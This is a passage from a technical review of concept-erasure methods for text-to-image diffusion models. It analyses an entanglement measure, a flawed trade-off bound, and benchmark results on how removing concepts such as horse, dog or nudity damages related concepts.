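A thorough edit projects out the whole horse direction by subtracting from every vector its component along "horse". The horse vector becomes zero. The donkey vector loses 0.64 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) and becomes (0.288, −0.384, 0.6). Its shared component drops from 0.8 to 0.288, and its horse-only component becomes negative, which the rest of the network may never have received as input during training.

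A cautious edit removes only the horse-specific number. This leaves the donkey intact, but the horse becomes (0.8, 0, 0), which still describes a hoofed animal with a mane. If the prompt adds a jockey and a racetrack, the rest of the network can rebuild a horse from what remains, because its training images of that setting usually included horses.

Between these two edits, the donkey's loss grows in proportion to how much of the horse direction is removed. Projecting out half of that direction leaves the horse at half strength and the donkey's shared part at 0.544. The overlap between the two concepts determines how fast the loss grows. Full projection removes 64 percent of the donkey's shared part here, but it would remove only 9 percent if the shared number were 0.3 instead of 0.8 in both unit vectors.

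### How to estimate κ

Wang and colleagues replace the three numbers with activations from the real network. They choose one cross-attention layer and one sampling step, and record the layer's output for a prompt, averaged over the positions in the image. A concept's activation region is the set of all such outputs for prompts whose images show the concept. They then widen each region to include every point within a radius ρ. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its widened region $R_u$ that also belongs to some other concept:

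$$\kappa=\frac{\text{volume of } R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c}{\text{volume of } R_u}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples.

1. They pick ten plausible neighbors of the target and three unrelated controls, such as a cactus, a jellyfish and a melon.
2. They insert each concept's name into the same 50 prompt templates and run Stable Diffusion 1.4 at w = 7.5. At step 25 of 50, they record the output of the cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, which gives 50 vectors per concept.
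3. They average each concept's vectors to find its center. A candidate counts as a neighbor if its center is closer to the target's than the 25th percentile of all distances between centers in the pool. Distance here means 1 minus the cosine.
4. They set the radius ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own vectors, which is 0.15 for "horse".
5. The estimate of κ is the share of the target's vectors that have at least one neighbor's vector within that radius.

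The procedure needs 700 runs per target, each of which can stop halfway, and no training.

| Target | κ | Neighbors found |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Car | 0.83 | convertible, coupe, hatchback, minivan, sedan, SUV, van |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
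| Butterfly | 0.66 | seven, including moth, dragonfly and monarch butterfly |
| Tree | 0.63 | cedar, cypress, maple, oak, pine, spruce |
| Fish | 0.52 | eight, including salmon, trout and eel |
| Snake | 0.37 | seven, including cobra, python and rattlesnake |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

The number of neighbors doesn't determine κ. "Horse" has seven neighbors and "castle" has six. But mares alone cover 78 percent of the horse vectors, while each of castle's neighbors covers 5 to 12 percent of the castle vectors.

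Small differences in κ mean little. If the 50 vectors count as independent samples, an estimate of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order of the four animals from cat to dog is uncertain. κ also varies with the step and layer at which it is measured. At step 10, castle's κ is 0.77, close to horse's 0.80. Across six layers, castle's κ ranges from 0 to 0.39, and at one layer it is higher than cat's. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of the concepts, which is more stable.

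One of their stability checks also conflicts with their other figures. They report that castle's κ stays at 0.27 even when a stricter threshold leaves it with one neighbor, but if no neighbor covers more than 12 percent, κ with a single neighbor can't exceed 0.12.

### When the neighbor is a kind of the target

All five neighbors of the concept "dog" are dogs. A developer who wants no dogs in a model's images also wants no beagles. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this view and counts it as evasion if a model still draws a subclass, such as laptops, after the broader class, electronics, has been erased. Wang and colleagues instead count the loss of beagles as damage, so any method that removes every dog must fail by their standard.

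The same problem affects horse to a lesser degree, since ponies, mares, stallions and foals are all horses. Of the other three neighbors, donkeys cover 41 percent of the horse vectors, zebras 30 percent and mules 22 percent. Without the four kinds of horse, κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81. But subtypes don't always produce a high κ. Snake's neighbors are all snakes, and its κ is only 0.37.

### The trade-off bound

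*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already stated a theorem in which the unavoidable loss of fidelity grows with entanglement. Wang and colleagues' version is

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

- **ε** is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model's image shows the target. An ε of 0.05 means that no prompt produces a horse more than 5 percent of the time.
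- **γ** limits the collateral movement. It is an upper limit on the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for all other concepts.
- **L** is a limit on sensitivity. If an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the image shows a given concept changes by at most $L$ times $d$.
- **κ** is the entanglement coefficient.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After removal, it can produce one with probability at most ε, so its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, and their prompts' activations in that shared part move at least as far. The average movement over the other concepts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

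To estimate L, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in the unedited model that differed, for example, by a synonym, the setting or the animal. The probability changed by at most 0.174 per unit of activation distance. With that value and an ε of 0.05, removing horse requires each horse activation to move by at least 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts have to move by an average of at least 4.4 units when horse is removed and 1.5 when castle is removed. If half of the images for some prompts may still show a horse, the 4.4 falls to 2.3.

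The bound also implies that no edit can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0 unless κ = 0. This result is weaker than it sounds, because ε = 0 means that no prompt has any chance of producing the target.

### Where the proof fails

κ is a share of the target's region, but the average in γ is taken over the prompts of all other concepts. To connect the two, the proof uses an extra assumption, stated in the appendix, that the share of other concepts' prompts falling in the overlap is at least κ. For horse, this would mean at least 81 percent of all prompts about other things, including violins and volcanoes, produce activations inside the widened horse region. Suppose a model can generate 1,000 other concepts and seven of them overlap with horse. Even if every prompt for those seven falls in the overlap, the share is 0.7 percent.

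Wang and colleagues' own measurements do not fit the bound. After STEREO removed "horse", activations for castles and cars moved by an average of 2.1 units. If most other concepts move about as little, the average over all of them is also close to 2.1. But the model still produced horses for 7.5 percent of the indirect prompts, and the bound requires an average of at least 4.3 when ε is 7.5 percent and L is the measured 0.174. So either L is larger than measured, some untested prompts still produce horses far more often, or the assumption about the overlap is wrong.

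The two shares can differ even for a single pair of concepts. Most of labrador's region may lie inside dog's, giving "labrador" a κ near 1, yet erasing labradors would affect only the small part of dog's region they occupy. A better bound would average the damage over the neighbors alone and use the share of the neighbors' prompts that fall in the target's region.

**Minimum displacement.** The first step of the proof covers only prompts that produced a horse. To include donkeys, the proof extends the minimum movement "by continuity" to every activation within the radius ρ. But continuity guarantees similar movement only at sufficiently small distances, and ρ may be larger than that. An edit can also treat two prompts differently even if their activations at one layer are close. It can respond to the word "horse" and ignore "donkey", and UnGuide chooses between two models separately for each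 prompt. In the vector example, assuming similar movement throughout the radius amounts to allowing only the projection and ruling out the cautious edit, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

A method may also suppress a concept without measurably changing the activations being monitored. SEOT, which changes the prompt's text vectors during sampling, suppressed the target in 82.6 percent of the images from prompts that named it, yet caused no measurable change in the activations at a layer in the later half of the U-Net.

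L limits how much harm a given movement of activations can do, but it doesn't imply that movement must do harm. Activations for dog's neighbors moved by similar average distances under ESD (235 units) and STEREO (257 units), yet ESD kept 93.5 percent of those neighbors and STEREO kept 1.8 percent. The bound would therefore not guarantee the loss of any neighbor, such as donkey, even if every step of the proof held.

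Wang and colleagues present STEREO as a method that operates at the bound. For each of five targets, they put κ, ε and the measured movement of the neighbors into the formula and solve for L. The results range from 0.0032 to 0.0035, a spread of 7.8 percent, which they take as a sign of one underlying constant. But they calculated L from the same points it is supposed to explain, and it is about fifty times smaller than the 0.174 from the prompt pairs. They attribute the gap to local and global sensitivity. The two values also come from different layers and from activations they averaged differently, so they aren't directly comparable.

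The agreement depends on taking κ from the middle of the U-Net and the movement from a later layer, although the paper also lists κ for that later layer. With the later layer's κ values, the same formula gives an L between 0.0015 and 0.0050, and the spread grows to 112 percent. The rank correlation between κ and STEREO's movement falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe STEREO's damage on castle as well above the minimum predicted from κ, which is hard to reconcile with STEREO operating at the bound.

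Removing a concept could plausibly harm related ones by shifting their activations. Wang and colleagues removed "horse" with six methods, and in every case activations for ponies, donkeys and deer moved at least as far as those for castles and cars, usually much further. Under TRUST, which fine-tunes selected neurons, the average shift was 15.8 units for horses, 8.8 for the related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated concepts. Experiments are needed to find out whether a better method could avoid this spillover.

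### Thirteen methods on the same targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods for removing dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A CLIP classifier assigned each image to one of 65 concepts. "Target removed" is the share of images from prompts naming the target that the classifier labeled as something else. "Neighbors kept" is the classifier's accuracy on each neighbor after the edit divided by its accuracy before, so a drop from 80 to 60 percent counts as 75 percent kept. All figures are averages over the five targets, except those for SAeUron, which has no result for castle.

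| Method | What it changes | Target removed | Neighbors kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Attention matrices | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | Text vectors, during sampling | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | Weights | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | Weights of selected neurons | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EDiff | Weights | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | Added attention gates | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
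| AdvUnlearn | Weights, against hostile prompts | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | Text vectors, during sampling | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | Internal features, during sampling | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | Noise prediction, during sampling | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | Weights most tied to the target | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | Attention matrices, repeatedly | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
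| STEREO | Weights, against hostile prompts | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method scores above both 90 percent on removal and 80 percent on preserving related concepts. TRUST comes closest, falling 3.6 points short on preservation. (STEREO's 99.8 is probably a misprint, since its results for the five targets average 98.5.) Damage falls mainly on related concepts, and only STEREO loses a large share of the unrelated ones. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) found similar spillover in a separate benchmark of more than 100 concepts, though it uses "concept entanglement" to mean the damage rather than the overlap.

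In the table, the amount a method removes doesn't determine how much it preserves. CPE removes about as much as STEREO but keeps four times as many neighbors, and SAeUron does worse than TRUST on all three measures. Wang and colleagues ran each method at a single setting, so the table doesn't show how much its results would change at other settings. They ran UCE without its main protection for neighbors, a list of concepts to preserve, and used Safe Latent Diffusion at its most aggressive setting.

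To test leakage, Wang and colleagues wrote indirect prompts from words that often accompany the target in LAION captions, such as "saddle" and "racetrack" for horse. The unmodified model produced the target in 58.7 percent of images from these prompts. The rate fell to 27.6 percent with SAeUron, 24.5 percent with SEOT, 10.5 percent with UCE, 3.5 percent with STEREO and 0.5 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion. They use this rate as a proxy for ε, but ε covers the worst possible prompt, and these prompts are ordinary. Safe Latent Diffusion, which has the lowest rate here, failed against most of the adversarial prompts in Choi and colleagues' test on nudity.

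The classifier is another weak point. Wang and colleagues found that it could tell the five targets apart with 97 percent accuracy on true examples, but they didn't report how often it confuses a mare with a horse or a labrador with a retriever. The scores for neighbors depend on these distinctions.

### Does the damage follow κ?

Wang and colleagues later tested four of the methods on five more targets with intermediate κ values, bringing the total to ten. Each cell shows the percentage of neighbors kept, and the last row shows the rank correlation with κ, calculated here over all ten targets.

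| Target | κ | ESD | EDiff | SalUn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 67.6 | 32.0 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 25.1 |
| Fish | 0.52 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 67.5 | 23.2 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 82.4 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 87.4 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 39.4 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 13.8 |
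| Car | 0.83 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 66.8 | 16.0 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 93.5 | 80.3 | 58.0 | 1.8 |
| Rank correlation | | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.81 |

For STEREO, κ predicts the order of the damage quite well. For ESD it predicts almost nothing, and ESD did best on dog, the target with the highest κ. This is partly because ESD removed only 75 percent of the dogs, and a weak edit does little damage to related concepts, whatever the overlap. An aggressive method can also do serious damage when κ is low, as when STEREO destroyed two-thirds of castle's neighbors.

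On Stable Diffusion 1.4, only three combinations in the published per-target results pass both thresholds: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that low-κ concepts can be removed cleanly, but the results with indirect prompts weaken that interpretation for two of the three. SEOT lowered the rate of indirect recovery for castle only from 9.5 to 6.5 percent. For snake, the rate was 6.8 percent with ESD and 6.0 percent in the unmodified model. Only AdvUnlearn, which lowered the rate for castle to 1.0 percent, both passed the thresholds and removed its target cleanly under indirect prompts. The per-target results cover only seven of the thirteen methods. UCE's scores varied so much between targets that it may have passed on one of them.

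### Results on SDXL and FLUX

On Stable Diffusion XL, Wang and colleagues tested three targets with ESD.

| Target | κ on SDXL | Target removed | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

The neighbors are damaged more as κ rises, and weaker removal can't explain the order, since ESD removed dog least thoroughly. But three points are little evidence for a trend. Cat and castle both pass the two thresholds at κ values where no published result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. Castle's κ also rose from 0.27 to 0.72 between the models. A developer therefore can't reuse a κ value, or a cutoff for safe κ values, from another model.

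FLUX.1-schnell has no cross-attention layer like the one Wang and colleagues measured, so they used a substitute estimate. It gave values of 0.97 to 1.00 for dog, cat and castle, but also 0.99 for an airplane compared with a teapot, which means it can't separate related concepts from unrelated ones. ESD removed 78 to 85 percent of the three targets but kept only 36 to 41 percent of their neighbors, compared with 95 to 99 percent of the unrelated concepts. ESD changed different layers and used different settings on each model, so these figures don't show that FLUX is more entangled.

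The overlap does not have to come from the text encoder. The same estimator gave a κ of 0 for all five main targets in FLUX's T5 text encoder. In the CLIP text vectors of Stable Diffusion XL, nine of ten concepts had a κ of 1. Replacing the encoder might therefore reduce overlap in the text without protecting related concepts.

### Evidence from other methods and models

FADE, a method outside the thirteen, appears to do what none of them did. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) present it in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*. It trains a small add-on with a penalty for changing the target's closest neighbors. They used it to remove nine kinds of dog, flower and bird from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Classifiers then failed to recognize the target in 99.6 to 100 percent of the images meant to show it, but still recognized its five nearest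 neighbors in 89.8 to 97.3 percent of theirs. These targets also avoid the subtype problem, because a German shepherd, for example, is not a kind of Pomeranian. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports a method that preserves dog breeds and flowers better than those it was compared with.

FADE's results still don't refute the trade-off. The main tests only use prompts that name the breed, so indirect prompts could often produce it. The five neighbors in the test are also the five that the training protected. Thakral and colleagues calculate a balance score, the harmonic mean of removal and preservation. FADE scored 94.6 to 98.6 with classifiers but 59.5 with 40 human participants, though no other method scored higher with the participants.

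The same study supports the link between closeness and damage. Thakral and colleagues plotted accuracy on the neighbors against their CLIP similarity to the target. ESD began to fail on neighbors with a similarity of 78 percent, while SPM, which adds small removable adapters, did not begin to fail until about 90 percent.

A correlation between overlap and damage doesn't show that overlap causes the damage, since dogs and castles differ in many other ways. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) varied which training examples an algorithm had to forget and found that all the algorithms it tested did worse when those examples were more entangled with the rest. But choosing different examples changes the data as well as the overlap, so this design doesn't isolate the effect of overlap either.

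Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. In the final phase of training, they let biology articles update only a small reserved set of parameters. The length of this phase varied between models, from none of the training to all of it. The longer the phase, the further the model's representations of biology moved away from those of other subjects. They then removed biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods.

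Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the same increase in test loss on biology. With two of the methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most separated models did. With the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped. They acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. Their results are still the most direct evidence that overlap causes collateral damage, though the models are small and produce text instead of images. The results also suggest that the damage depends on how a model was trained as well as on the concepts.

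### Using κ before an edit

A developer should first list the related concepts to remove and those to keep, then base the estimate only on those to keep. If the goal is a model without horses, mares should be removed too, so the estimate should use concepts such as donkeys and zebras. If it includes mares, a high κ may only reflect that the target has subtypes.

The developer has to compute the estimate on the model they will edit. Using 200 templates instead of 50 lowers the standard error of a value near 0.8 from about 0.06 to 0.03. Repeating the measurement at several layers and steps shows whether the ranking is stable. The developer should also compute κ for pairs of unrelated concepts. If κ is high for those pairs, as it is on FLUX, the estimate isn't usable.

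The developer can use the same vectors to compute the reverse share, the fraction of each neighbor's vectors that lie within the radius of a target vector, and see which neighbors are most exposed. If 80 percent of the donkey vectors but only 10 percent of the zebra vectors lie close to a horse vector, donkeys should get more of the test images and be included on any list of concepts to preserve.

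κ doesn't predict what percentage of donkeys a model will lose, since the methods in the comparison kept anywhere from 15 to 97 percent of horse's neighbors. It helps to rank several planned removals by risk. For a target with a low κ, a strong method is worth trying first. For one with a high κ, the developer should expect to choose between leakage and damage, and should decide in advance which neighbors the product can do without. Running indirect prompts on the unedited model is useful at this stage too. If they rarely produce the target to begin with, as with castle, a low leakage rate after the edit is no achievement.

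Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so nobody knows whether κ works for nudity, violence, artistic styles or real people. For nudity, a developer would have to choose the neighbors by hand, perhaps swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustration. A sensible first step would be a small trial that removes one low-κ concept and one high-κ concept, using the same method at similar strength. UCE is fast enough for this. If removing the high-κ concept doesn't do more damage to its neighbors, the developer has no reason to rely on κ for that model.

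## Choosing a removal method that limits the damage

No method in Wang and colleagues' comparison removed a strongly overlapping concept without harming neighboring concepts, but the amount of harm varied widely. A developer can reduce the harm by choosing a better anchor concept, preserving vulnerable concepts during the edit, and changing a smaller part of the model.

### Where the damage lands

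Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped how erasing one concept affects others. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one class at a time from Stable Diffusion, with the empty prompt as the anchor, then generated 500 images of every class. A concept counted as intact if an ImageNet classifier ranked it among its top five predictions. The resulting concept graph has an arrow from each erased concept to each concept that the erasure damaged.

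Most of the damage falls on closely related concepts. After "English springer", a breed of spaniel, was erased, the classifier found no springers and recognized the other four dog breeds much less often. Results for vehicles and buildings barely changed. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh's style, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 classes.

The graph is asymmetric. Erasing concept A can harm concept B more than erasing B harms A, so a developer has to check both directions.

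The model got worse at drawing two unrelated concepts, "bell cote" (a small roof structure that holds bells) and "oboe", whichever concept was erased. The unmodified model already drew them poorly, with about 60 percent recognized, compared with nearly 100 percent for most classes. A small disturbance may be enough to make such a weakly learned concept unrecognizable. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". Tests of collateral damage should therefore include concepts that the model already draws poorly, even if they are unrelated to the target.

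### Where to send the erased concept

A small calculation shows why the anchor matters. Suppose a layer multiplies each concept's vector by a matrix, and an edit makes the smallest change to the matrix that sends "horse" to its anchor. If the concept vectors have length 1, every other concept then moves by

$$\text{distance from horse to anchor}\times\text{cosine between horse and that concept}$$

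In the earlier three-number example, the cosine between horse and donkey was 0.64. If the anchor is a vector of zeros, at distance 1 from the horse, the donkey moves by 0.64. If the anchor is a mule at (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), the distance is 0.42 and the donkey moves by 0.27. A concept with no overlap doesn't move in either case. Real edits pass through many nonlinear layers, but the calculation is consistent with damage being concentrated in related concepts and with a nearby anchor reducing it.

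Bui and colleagues tested seven anchors for one concept in each of five groups. A synonym did the least damage but also removed the target least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In every group, a close relative that wasn't a synonym gave the best preservation, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for such a relative automatically. With ε for the original model's prediction, ε′ for the edited model's, $c$ for the target and $a$ for the anchor, it solves

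$$\min_{\epsilon'}\ \max_{a}\ \bigl\|\epsilon'(c)-\epsilon(a)\bigr\|^2+\lambda\,\bigl\|\epsilon'(a)-\epsilon(a)\bigr\|^2$$

Training the weights lowers both terms, which makes the target look like the anchor while leaving the anchor unchanged. The search for the anchor $a$ raises both terms. It avoids synonyms of the target, whose predictions are too close to the target's to make the first term large. A large second term means that the edit is disturbing $a$, which usually means $a$ is a neighbor of the target. With the first term alone, the search would favor the most distant concept available, so the outcome depends on λ and on the vocabulary. AGE searches over blends of a few words instead of single words.

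In their main object test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten ImageNet classes at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four combinations of classes. The percentages are based on the classifier's top guess. CA (concept ablation) retrains a model to treat the target as a generic concept, and AP is adversarial preservation, explained below.

| Method | Erased classes not recognized | Retained classes recognized | FID |
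|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 22.0% | 78.0% | 16.1 |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 19.1 |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 17.9 |
| CA | 98.4% | 44.2% | 16.6 |
| MACE | 99.3% | 47.4% | 16.9 |
| AP | 98.6% | 55.2% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% | 16.1 |

AGE comes within five points of the unmodified model on the retained classes. The other methods use fixed anchors or targets, but they differ from AGE in other ways, so the seven-anchor experiment is clearer evidence that the anchor matters. The ten classes are also easy to tell apart, so this test is much easier than one with ponies and donkeys.

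For nudity, AGE tried anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". At a threshold of 0.5, NudeNet flagged 1.5 percent of AGE's I2P images, compared with 1.7 percent for AP and 2.4 percent for ESD. AGE also had a lower FID than AP, 14.20 against 15.52. At a threshold of 0.3, however, AP had the lower flagged rate, 3.6 percent against AGE's 5.1 percent, although Bui and colleagues call AGE's advantage consistent across thresholds.

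Many developers still pick a generic anchor by hand. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity, "laptop" for a MacBook and "cat" for Grumpy Cat. *AutoAnchor* (2026) uses the model's cross-attention to refine the anchor's text vector. This improved the erasure score by 6.3 percent and the retention score by 6.7 percent for "Mickey Mouse", but by only 3.6 and 0.6 percent for "nude". *SELECT* (2025) proposes testing how much a result depends on the anchor by repeating each removal with seven kinds of anchor and recording how much of the target survives on average and how often an anchor fails.

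With a close anchor, the model draws the anchor in place of the removed concept, a drawback that preservation scores don't measure. Drawing a spaniel instead of a springer is harmless, but redirecting one actor's name to a similar actor would create unwanted pictures of the second actor.

### Holding vulnerable concepts in place

Edits such as UCE protect a list of concepts that the developer writes in advance. Adversarial preservation, which Bui and several of the same coauthors introduced in 2024, searches for the concepts that need protection while training runs. It looks for the concept whose prediction the edit has disturbed most, and adds a penalty for that disturbance:

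$$\max_{a}\ \bigl\|\epsilon'(a)-\epsilon(a)\bigr\|^2$$

If the donkey's prediction has moved by 0.3, the zebra's by 0.1 and the violin's by 0.01, the penalty applies to the donkey. Once training has pulled the donkey's prediction back, the zebra may become the most disturbed concept and receive the penalty. The second term of AGE works the same way, except that the protected concept also serves as the anchor.

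The approach relies on finding a change to the weights that removes the target without damaging the related concept most sensitive to the edit. It also needs a way to recognize synonyms, because when a developer erases "nudity", the word most affected may well be "naked", and protecting that word would undo the edit.

In the object test above, AP preserved more of the retained classes than any method except AGE. With artists' styles, it removed the target somewhat more strongly than AGE (a CLIP score of 21.57 against 22.44, where lower is better) but preserved other styles slightly less well (30.13 against 30.45, where higher is better). Preserving vulnerable concepts therefore helps, but it doesn't replace choosing a good anchor.

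CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a gate to each cross-attention layer, which controls whether the erasure applies to the text it receives. An anchoring loss trains the gates to leave the layer's output unchanged for other concepts. "Anchoring" here means holding a concept in place, not redirecting it. In the calculation above, changing the matrix shifts the output for "donkey" in proportion to its overlap with "horse". A gate is nonlinear, so it can open for "horse" and stay shut for "donkey". This requires only that the two text vectors be distinguishable, which is a weaker condition than having no overlap.

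*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* compares CPE with several other methods, including its own, ItD, on removing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the FID between each edited model's images and the unmodified model's images for 10,000 real user prompts.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognized | 100 other celebrities recognized | FID, user prompts |
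|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2.8% | 63.61 |
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% | 9.46 |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 11.10 |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 4.18 |
| ItD | 0% | 89.1% | 0.91 |

The unmodified model scores 89.1 percent on the other celebrities, so CPE loses less than a point. But the methods also used these 100 people in training, so the table doesn't show how well they preserve celebrities who weren't included. CPE preserved related objects less well in Wang and colleagues' test, keeping 72 percent of neighbors. For nudity, it left 40 NudeNet detections on I2P, with a slightly better FID than the unmodified model (13.89 against 14.73). Each additional target needs its own trained modules.

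A gate can also restrict an edit to part of the picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a second stage that runs part of the network to find where traces of the target still draw attention, then weakens the attention there in a second pass. Where those traces have a total weight of 0.7, the location keeps 30 percent of that attention, and it keeps all of it where they have no weight.

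### Splitting activations into features

Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off can have unwanted effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. For an activation $e$, it computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

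TopK keeps the largest K numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat e$ as close to $e$ as possible. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one tends to have a narrower meaning than an ordinary unit.

ItD, short for Interpret then Deactivate, applies an autoencoder inside the text encoder. It lists the features that are most active for the target concept, then removes from that list any that are also active for the concepts to be kept. Suppose "nudity" activates features 17, 42 and 88, and "person" activates 17 and 60. ItD then suppresses 42 and 88 but leaves 17, which may represent the human body. It also uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect whether a prompt contains a target concept. If the prompt doesn't, the original text vectors pass through unchanged, which is why images from harmless prompts hardly differ.

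The method assumes that the target concept has features that the retained concepts don't share. Retaining more concepts rules out more features, and in the extreme case leaves none to suppress.

When ItD removed 100 artists' styles, the CLIP score for those styles fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while other styles and celebrities kept their original scores. MACE reduced recognition of those celebrities to 10.8 percent in the same test. When ItD was used to remove nudity, I2P prompts still produced 18 detections, and prompts from the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded 12.6 percent of the time. Ten of the 18 detections were male genitalia, compared with seven for the unmodified model. The autoencoder for people and styles was trained on all the tested names, so only the user prompts were new.

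Using an autoencoder doesn't guarantee that concepts can be separated. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses one to suppress features in the denoising network instead of the text encoder. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* that SAeUron reduced nudity on I2P from 17.9 to 2.4 percent of images and raised FID by only 0.33. But 46 percent of Ring-A-Bell attacks and 42 percent of MMA-Diffusion attacks still succeeded. In Wang and colleagues' test on objects, SAeUron preserved just 59 percent of neighboring concepts, considerable damage that its good FID on ordinary captions didn't reflect.

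### Projecting the edit away from benign features

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, accept that the autoencoder's features still overlap and remove the overlap with geometry. Their method works in four steps:

1. It finds the features that respond more strongly to sensitive prompts than to comparable harmless ones.
2. It subtracts these features from the activation and encodes the result again. The harmless features whose values shift most are the "coupled" ones, which need protection.
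3. It projects the sensitive direction onto the space orthogonal to all the coupled features.
4. It subtracts only this projected direction, multiplied by a strength λ.

In two dimensions, take the sensitive direction from the earlier example of negative guidance, with 0.6 for "person", the coupled feature, and 0.8 for "bare skin". The activation for a nude portrait is (1, 0.8). Direct subtraction gives

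$$(1,\ 0.8)-(0.6,\ 0.8)=(0.4,\ 0)$$

The skin is gone, but so is most of the person. The protected direction is (1, 0), and the sensitive direction's component along it is 0.6. Removing that component gives the projected direction:

$$(0.6,\ 0.8)-0.6\times(1,\ 0)=(0,\ 0.8)$$

Subtracting this from the activation leaves (1, 0). At λ = 3, the setting Shi and colleagues chose, the result is (1, −1.6). A larger λ makes the "bare skin" component more negative but leaves the "person" component at 1.

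The projection leaves less of the sensitive direction to subtract as its overlap with the protected directions grows. If the cosine between the sensitive direction and a protected one is 0.6, 80 percent of the sensitive direction's length remains, but at 0.95 only 31 percent does. If the sensitive direction lies entirely within the span of the protected features, nothing remains. OrthoEraser therefore assumes that harmful content has a part that no protected feature shares, and that subtracting this part is enough to remove the content.

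On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 646 to 5 and barely changed the CLIP score on harmless captions, from 31.34 to 31.33. Attack success fell from 83.1 to 2.7 percent on Ring-A-Bell, but only from 98.7 to 34.6 percent on P4D. For violence, the rate fell from 40.1 to 15.6 percent, slightly worse than RECE's 14.2 percent.

The comparison between the FID of 1.15 and the next-best method's 16.64 is doubtful, because Shi and colleagues measured theirs against the original model's images, whereas the values listed for other methods resemble those that earlier papers measured against real photographs. The ablation may not isolate the benefit of the projection either, because its results without projection (17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64) are identical to those of SNCE, a competing method. Settings of λ above 3 visibly changed other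 content, which suggests that the protected features don't cover everything worth keeping. Shi and colleagues did not test named neighbors.

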